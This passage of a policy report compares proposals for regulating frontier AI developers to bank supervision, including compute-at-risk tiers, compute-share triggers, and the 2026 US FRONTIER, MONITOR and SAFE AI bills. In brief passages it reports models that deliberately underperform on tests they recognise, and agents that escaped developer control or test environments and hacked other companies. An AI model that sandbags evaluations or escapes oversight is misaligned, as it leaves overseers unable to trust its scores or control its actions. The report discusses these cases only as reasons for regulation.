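In his illustration the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the uncertainty alone puts the agent in that tier. This gives developers a reason to be open, but complete openness about tools would not get this agent out of the tier. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the result is 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer would also have to settle the doubts about reach.

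The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta gives an hour less weight if the tester is close to the developer or has limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

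The total is 588, below the 1,000 that the example requires in the strictest tier. An independent team with full access could add the missing 412 in 412 hours, while the developer's own team would need about 1,370 hours. A rich developer could still pass largely on its own work, although Mehta would also discount hours spent repeating earlier tests.

The third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The agent fails all three measures, so the developer must restrict its network connections, stop it from writing to the company's software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Independent evaluators must also test it before the developer can ask for a lower tier.

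### Seven ways the buffers could fail

Mehta lists seven failure modes and proposes remedies for each.

| Failure | Remedies he proposes |
|---|---|
| The industry captures its regulator | Waiting periods before officials join developers, disclosure of private meetings, in-house technical experts |
| The state abuses its access, for example to spy on developers or punish those out of favour | Legal limits on the use of data, judicial review, an expiry date unless lawmakers renew the system |
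| Compliance costs protect big developers from small ones | Lighter duties for small developers, free compliance tools, grants |
| Some countries don't take part | Shared minimum standards, mutual recognition, export controls |
| Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Cost-benefit reviews, coverage of frontier projects and key compute suppliers only |
| Developers race to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply, or hide their progress | Gradual increases in requirements, audits, penalties for false reports |
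| Developers improve their scores without reducing the danger | Standard scoring tables, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, outside audits |

Mehta considers the last of these structurally the most important, because banks have done the same thing. A bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models can choose favourable assumptions. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor at 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If that method gives $1 trillion, the bank must count at least $725 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure. Standard tables for autonomy and reach would serve a similar purpose.

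Another weakness of his formula is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading system. A developer's figure can therefore fall because a rival has released a more autonomous model, even though the developer's own model is as dangerous as before. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, no autonomy figure would change. The Basel score for banks has the same flaw. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage, and he would also tighten requirements for everyone when the industry's capabilities surge. His index of such surges relies partly on compute-at-risk, but it also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which would detect an industry-wide rise in autonomy.

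### Jensen's 5 percent rule

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, has suggested a much simpler trigger. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he told The Information in September 2026 that regulators should treat any company with more than about 5% of American or world AI computing power as systemically important and give it extra supervision like that of the largest banks. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), an article on the hedge fund news site HedgeCo, adds that Bridgewater wants regulators to interview staff at AI laboratories regularly about the dangers of new models. Jensen does not appear to have specified which agency should do this.

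Regular interviews would make oversight of AI developers more like that of large banks, which have resident examiners. Supervisors could learn of engineers' worries about a model months before the developer had to report on it.

The 5% rule works like the Basel score for systemic banks, but it uses one indicator, a company's share of the world's computing power, instead of 13. At most 19 companies can each hold more than 5%, so the rule would always cover few companies, and no one would have to revise the threshold as chips get cheaper. But it would miss a developer that built a dangerous model with 1% of the world's chips.

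The rule's coverage also depends on whether the holder is the owner of the chips or their user, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If the owner counts, the rule mainly covers the cloud companies, some of which are also developers, whereas counting the user brings in the developers that train the models. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) reports a forecast that the two companies will soon control most of the world's usable computing power. They would then have more than a quarter each on average, far above Jensen's threshold.

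Jensen has also said that regulators could cap how much computing power one company may hold. He compares this to position limits, which restrict how much of a financial contract one trader can own. A cap would forbid a company from becoming more important, rather than just making it costly, as a capital surcharge does for a bank. It could therefore prevent a government from becoming dependent on one developer, but it would do little about models trained below the limit.

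Bridgewater has a stake in its own proposals. It acknowledges that the taxes and rules it proposes would apply to itself, and observers told the New York Post that smoother adoption of AI could benefit its investments. Bridgewater's *Taking Stock of the New Paradigm* acknowledges that government involvement creates uncertainty for investors but argues that regulation can reduce the chance of harm that would set the technology back.

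### Regulating the company instead of the model

The fullest argument for making the company the unit of regulation is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Their sample legal text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept other amounts, or a test that counts only spending on computing power.

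Part of their case is that training compute has weaknesses as a regulatory threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Such models also do better at many tasks when given more time to reason, which uses computing power that a training threshold does not count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

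Triggers based on dangerous behaviour may instead discourage testing. If a law applied only once a developer had found that its model deceives people, the developer would have a reason not to test for deception.

Some dangers come from a developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or hire a saboteur. It might also own one model that acts skilfully by itself but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be.

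Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine, since a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks. Regulators approve a drug as a product because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators watch the bank itself because its failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and between reports if it was about to do something especially risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose a supervisor, and they deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would only require a developer to disclose its practices. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who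 answers to the board, and the strictest would resemble the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear plants.

One objection is that a developer could evade the law by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Two subsidiaries that each spent $600 million would both be below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that the same rule would count the subsidiaries' spending as $1.2 billion. They add that there are so few developers at the frontier that this would be obvious.

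They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. They concede that their approach would not be enough if many cheap models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have no good solution for the developers it would miss. They still think the biggest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear with them first.

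Research spending is also an imperfect measure of systemic importance. A developer with 300 million users could leave the class by cutting its research budget to $900 million, even if just as many people still relied on it. A test that covered companies with either high spending or many dependent customers would still include that developer.

### An industry body under a federal supervisor

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Thomas considers committees of agencies, such as FSOC, cumbersome. He would instead build a new supervisor around CAISI and place the industry body under it.

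Membership would be compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Foreign companies and those deploying models with published parameters would have to follow the rules without joining. The supervisor could change the threshold or designate a developer that had arranged its business to avoid it. Models would have to pass safety tests before any use, including internal use, which makes the proposal closer to licensing than the EU's system is.

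The design would help with the staff shortage that limits the EU's AI Office. A charge on computing power would fund the body, which could pay engineers about $1 million a year, far more than a government agency normally can.

An industry that writes its own rules may write weak ones. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the rule-making body's board and let the federal supervisor impose a rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one. He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, but they could just as easily all prefer lenient tests. The supervisor's power to intervene is therefore the better safeguard.

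### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial authorities in the EU can already designate a technology company for oversight because banks depend on it. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are and how easily those customers could replace it. A European financial authority then oversees the supplier, and can inspect it and issue recommendations. If the supplier ignores them, national regulators can ultimately order banks to stop using its service.

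The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also develops frontier models, but it was listed for its cloud business. If a bank uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, the overseer can examine Amazon's service but has no similar authority over how Anthropic trains the models.

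Britain's Treasury has a comparable power over suppliers to the country's financial sector. It had not designated any by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

Both regimes test for dependence, as the G-SIB list does. They cover only the harm a supplier could do to finance, so a developer would not qualify just because every hospital relied on it.

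### What would take the place of capital

Mehta's buffers are tests, audits and restrictions. They can make an accident less likely or less severe, but unlike a bank's capital, they cannot cover the losses afterwards.

In an article on interest.co.nz, Mendonca and Baily propose rules closer to bank capital requirements. Systemically important AI providers would have to show that they had spare systems, that they could switch to them in an emergency, and that competitors could replace them. Banks would face limits on how far they could rely on one AI provider, similar to the limits on how much they may lend to one borrower.

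Spare capacity can absorb an outage, but it is expensive. Suppose three developers serve 40%, 30% and 30% of a market and the largest one fails. The other two would have to increase their output by two-thirds to take on all its customers. They could not do so if they were already using all their chips, just as a failing bank has few buyers when its rivals are short of cash. Spare capacity also would not help if all the developers' models had the same flaw.

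### Whether a developer could be wound down

In Mehta's scheme, the equivalent of a bank's living will is a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. He notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause, which the company replaced in 2026 with roadmaps and risk reports. He thinks this change strengthens the case for a formal requirement.

A developer that runs out of money needs a plan to keep its model working under a new owner. In one respect this is easier than rescuing a bank, because a model's parameters do not disappear when customers leave. A buyer would still need enough chips and engineers who understood the system, and somebody would have to guard the parameters during the sale. The most capable buyer would probably be another large developer, so the sale could leave the government dependent on an even bigger company, as critics feared when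 JPMorgan bought First Republic.

Banks in difficulty can also borrow from the central bank. Mehta concedes that no comparable emergency tool exists for a model that has escaped its developer's control. If he is right, AI supervision has to rely more on prevention than bank supervision does.

### Whether safety can be scored

Like the G-SIB score, Mehta's estimate of compute-at-risk measures how much harm a failure could do. But the Basel Committee can take most of its figures from a bank's accounts, while ratings of autonomy and reach depend on judgment. One evaluator might rate the research agent at 0.6 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, and another at 0.8 and 0.2. Their estimates would be 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which differ by a factor of almost three.

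Scoring the safety of a model's behaviour is harder still. Mehta cites research showing that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, so a good safety score may show only that the model recognised the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think experts do not yet agree on which tendencies are dangerous or how to measure them. They want regulation to produce that knowledge first, so their trigger does not depend on it.

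Mehta expects critics to say that his ratios and tiers would only look rigorous and would give false assurance. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the bank rules, not their exact form, and that trial exercises would show whether the measures work. He adds that regulators have found risk-weighted assets useful even though they are imperfect estimates. These are fair reasons to try the measures, but not yet to rely on them. Supervisors regularly learn from bank losses where their estimates were wrong, but calibrating an AI score in the same way would require a series of disasters.

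### What the label would signal to investors and rivals

A list of systemically important developers would show lenders which companies the government considers vital. If lenders took being listed as a promise of rescue, the list would create the same moral hazard as in banking.

MetLife's case gives some reason to doubt that the label alone would have this effect. The insurer went to court to remove its designation, which it is unlikely to have done if it had expected valuable protection. A developer that borrows heavily to build data centres might value cheaper credit more than an insurer does. But Mehta's class includes no emergency loans or guarantees, so lenders would have to assume that help would come without any formal commitment.

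The proposals differ in how they would treat smaller competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, and Mehta would give small developers lighter duties. Thomas wants start-ups that train new frontier models to join his industry body so that they can vote on its rules. He warns that established developers would otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves, and argues that the cost of taking part is small compared with the cost of training such a model. This cost argument works for a start-up with billions of dollars, but less well for a university that has received free computing time.

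Some proposals would also make the public a part-owner of the companies the government is supposed to restrain. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take 50% of certain AI companies' shares for a public fund. Bridgewater proposes taxing the use of AI and spending the proceeds on AI shares for citizens, which critics say could amount to more public support for the industry. A government that held half of a developer, or had given the developer's shares to millions of voters, would lose money or popularity whenever it forced that developer to withdraw a model. Lenders could reasonably see public ownership as a stronger promise of protection than a place on a list of systemically important firms.

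## US laws and bills that single out the largest AI developers

Three states have passed laws for the developers of the most advanced AI models, but as of early December 2026, Congress has not. Any such federal bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the licence away if a developer broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

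The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents.

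The framework was a short outline, and Congress never turned it into law. Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking protection from competitors. Senate leaders held a long series of expert forums before writing any bills. The Trump administration, which took office in 2025, wanted fewer burdens on AI companies. Altman also changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

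In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

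### Licensing, designation and disclosure

A licensing law, in the narrow sense, forbids an activity or a release until an authority approves it, as when a bank needs a charter to open. People often use "licensing" more broadly for any strict AI law. Designation puts a named firm or model in a class with extra duties, as when FSOC designated MetLife. A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report certain facts but lets it release its model without approval.

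A power to block a release also differs from a licence in what happens when officials do nothing. If an agency needs 60 days to test a model and the developer wants to release it in 30, a licensing law keeps the model off the market until the agency finishes. If the agency only has the power to block releases, the developer can release the model on day 30 unless officials block it.

Officials' reluctance to act has often helped weak banks, but it would hurt a developer waiting for a licence. Refusing to license a model that nobody uses yet is also easier than withdrawing one that hospitals depend on. Officials lose this advantage after release, when revoking a licence could be as hard as closing a large bank.

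OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would require testing but not a licence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

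### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

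Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

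New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors wanted a stricter law, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's, with the same compute and revenue tests. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that closed Signature Bank in 2023.

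Illinois passed its own frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the first major federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely passes the revenue test, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The disclosure duties probably matter more, since they give investors, journalists and rival developers information they can check.

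### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part. Her reason therefore concerned the model's capabilities rather than the consequences of its developer failing.

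The draft covered large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they would have had to publish and follow a risk framework and hire an "independent verification organization" to check their compliance and the framework's quality. CAISI would have licensed these private verifiers, but the developers would not have needed a licence. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. No official could have blocked a release, though federal and state attorneys general could have asked a court for an injunction.

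In exchange, the draft would for three years have overridden state laws that specifically target AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could include all three state frontier laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

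### The original FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but replaced the $500 million test with tiers based on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
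|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published risk framework, a yearly independent audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

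A start-up that earns $30 million a year and spends $600 million on development would be in the large tier, though its revenue is far below the states' $500 million threshold. But a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous the models it used internally. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the tiers by saying that not every developer should face the same regulation.

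Under the bill, a large developer would have to file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This registration resembles a licence but works as disclosure, because the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement. The Commerce Department would publish the list of registered developers. Developers would be covered based on numerical criteria alone, without anyone designating them. In this respect the list resembles the G-SIB list more than FSOC's.

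The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. A model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition would not cover patients' deaths if a bankrupt developer switched off a model. Although the tiers pick out companies partly by financial size, the duties therefore have little to do with financial failure.

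The standard for verifiers could favour a model that many people rely on, because safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance a year of causing $500 billion of damage, or $5 billion a year on average. If one brings $20 billion of benefits a year and the other $2 billion, only the first could pass. In practice, a widely used model may also have more opportunities to do harm, and the verifier would have to judge both the benefits and the risk.

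Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. He liked its use of licensed verifiers because they can change their methods as models improve, whereas technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. But verifiers may be too lenient, since developers choose and pay them. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. The bill tries to prevent such leniency with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

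In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised other objections. It criticised the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before release, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could make a preliminary finding and issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a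 written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Violations could cost a developer $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion for ignoring an order for a year, and a wilful violation would be a crime. These penalties are a stronger threat than the EU's fine for ignoring a recall.

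However, orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed them, so inaction would favour the developer. Dividend limits on a bank that is short of capital don't need to be renewed. An important developer's customers and investors could lobby the Secretary to let each order lapse so that its model could return. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

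### Bans, kill switches and a Senate draft

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is a technical requirement rather than a licence or disclosure rule, and it would help officials enforce an emergency order to stop a model because the developer would have the means to comply.

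The Senate became more active in September, after AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control over the summer. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On the 15th, Hawley and Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

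Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any licensing bill because it leaves developers no way to win approval. A ban also has to define superintelligence clearly enough for officials to recognise it before anyone has built it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Sanders's bill, Hawley's, or a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

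### The three texts of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier bills as of early December. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. That week, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the two earlier House texts.

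| Text | Who is covered | Approval before release | Who tests or assesses | What officials can block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | No | Licensed private verifiers | Nothing without a court | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in tiers | No | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
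| Revised FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | No | Independent verifiers | Dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Yes | Independent verifiers | Any release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | No separate licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Unacceptably dangerous releases, with emergency halts | Stronger state laws survive |

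Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies, and for legislation requiring them at every company. The revised FRONTIER Act remains mostly a disclosure and audit law with an emergency brake, and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, as resident examiners do at the largest banks, and test models before internal use or release. Developers would not need a separate licence, but the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

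The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer may expand its capabilities or the resources it puts into development. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, a limit on growth would not affect existing customers.

Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself, and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy compared the requirement to a company showing that it had done its homework and having an outsider check it. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other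 measures would start after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the draft in March 2027.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version of the bill they wrote together. Any of the three would need President Trump's signature, or enough votes in both houses to override his veto.

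### The compute test and Kaplan's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. David Sacks's figure of about 10<sup>27</sup> for leading models is therefore too high for most of Anthropic's models that year.

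If Kaplan's totals include everything the laws count, some of the world's most capable models are not frontier models under SB 53 or the original FRONTIER Act. They could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and sets no expiry date. SB 53 uses the same words. A company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model therefore remains a frontier developer, even if all its later models are smaller. It can, however, leave the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, because those depend on revenue and spending over a rolling 36-month period.

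But most of the duties concern frontier models, and the company's continuing status does little to extend them to its other models. A developer might train one model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and then a better one, from scratch, with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would still need a framework for the first model, but it would not have to publish a report on the second or include it in the framework, and the Secretary could not use an emergency order to stop the second model. If that model escaped the developer's control, the developer might not have to report it.

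Additional training can close part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act's total includes computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If the developer used another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the second model further, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the model would be covered. The EU's recital counts computation that a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one, but the Act's definition does not mention it.

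The original FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Every two years, they would have to review whether it still covered the models that pose catastrophic risks, taking account of more efficient training. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and lowering the threshold to cover it would require a new law.

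Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would avoid this problem because it is based on research spending, not compute. A simpler fix would be to keep the compute threshold to decide which developers are covered, then apply the duties to all of a covered developer's most capable models, regardless of their compute.

### One national rulebook or fifty

Technology companies mainly want federal law to replace state law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that this would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

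CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for a company that sells AI products in every state, but much weaker for frontier safety rules, because only three states have such laws and two of those are nearly the same. The original FRONTIER Act would also have left states free to regulate how people use AI, so it could have delivered only a small part of CCIA's $600 billion.

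The industry has been losing the argument over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, and the July bill would have overridden only certain kinds of frontier rules. None of the three December texts would override stronger state laws. In September a coalition including ARI (2026) had urged senators to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and to require independent audits and binding safety standards written by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act would set such a minimum, but it does not include the binding standards.

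AI developers have also lobbied for their own versions. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

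Opponents of licensing have long argued that it helps the companies that already hold licences. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this argument to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He warned that big AI companies wanted a government-approved cartel that would shield them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He invests in start-ups, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

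Part of the mechanism is that an application costs large and small developers the same amount. A $20 million application takes 0.04% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, and 20% at one that brings in $100 million. Delay may hurt a start-up more than the cost of applying. A start-up that spends $40 million a month and waits four months for approval spends $160 million before it can sell anything, while an established developer keeps selling last year's model.

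Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly all small companies, but the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold may protect start-ups less than they suggest. Reaching it takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $56 million. A well-funded start-up can afford this, although salaries and failed experiments add a lot to the cost.

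The FRONTIER Act limits the burden on newcomers by giving start-ups few duties and the largest developers many. A licensing law meant to keep dangerous models off the market cannot do this as easily, because there is little reason to exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Public funding for tests and strict deadlines for officials would reduce the burden, but letting developers go ahead when the agency misses a deadline would weaken the licence.

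Banking offers some evidence on how much entry rules matter. More than 2,000 new US banks opened between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened between 2009 and 2013, as regulation tightened. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any regulatory change, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. Regulation may have discouraged some entrants, but by that estimate it explains at most a quarter of the decline.

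The largest developers' lobbying does not fit the theory very well either. If licensing mainly protected them, they should be asking for it. Altman did in 2023, but he has since opposed it, and OpenAI's blueprint would not let the government's tester block a release. The developers may prefer mild rules to both licensing and open competition. They would also lose more than a start-up if an agency refused to approve a model they had spent billions on.

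## How the US government restrains and accommodates AI developers without a statute

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, yet in June 2026 federal officials took two of the most capable models off the market and persuaded a rival developer to hold back a third. In September the President accepted six companies' promises to supervise themselves. Officials relied on an executive order, export rules, private requests and a voluntary accord.

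### The June order

An executive order can tell federal agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot create new ones. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed one titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

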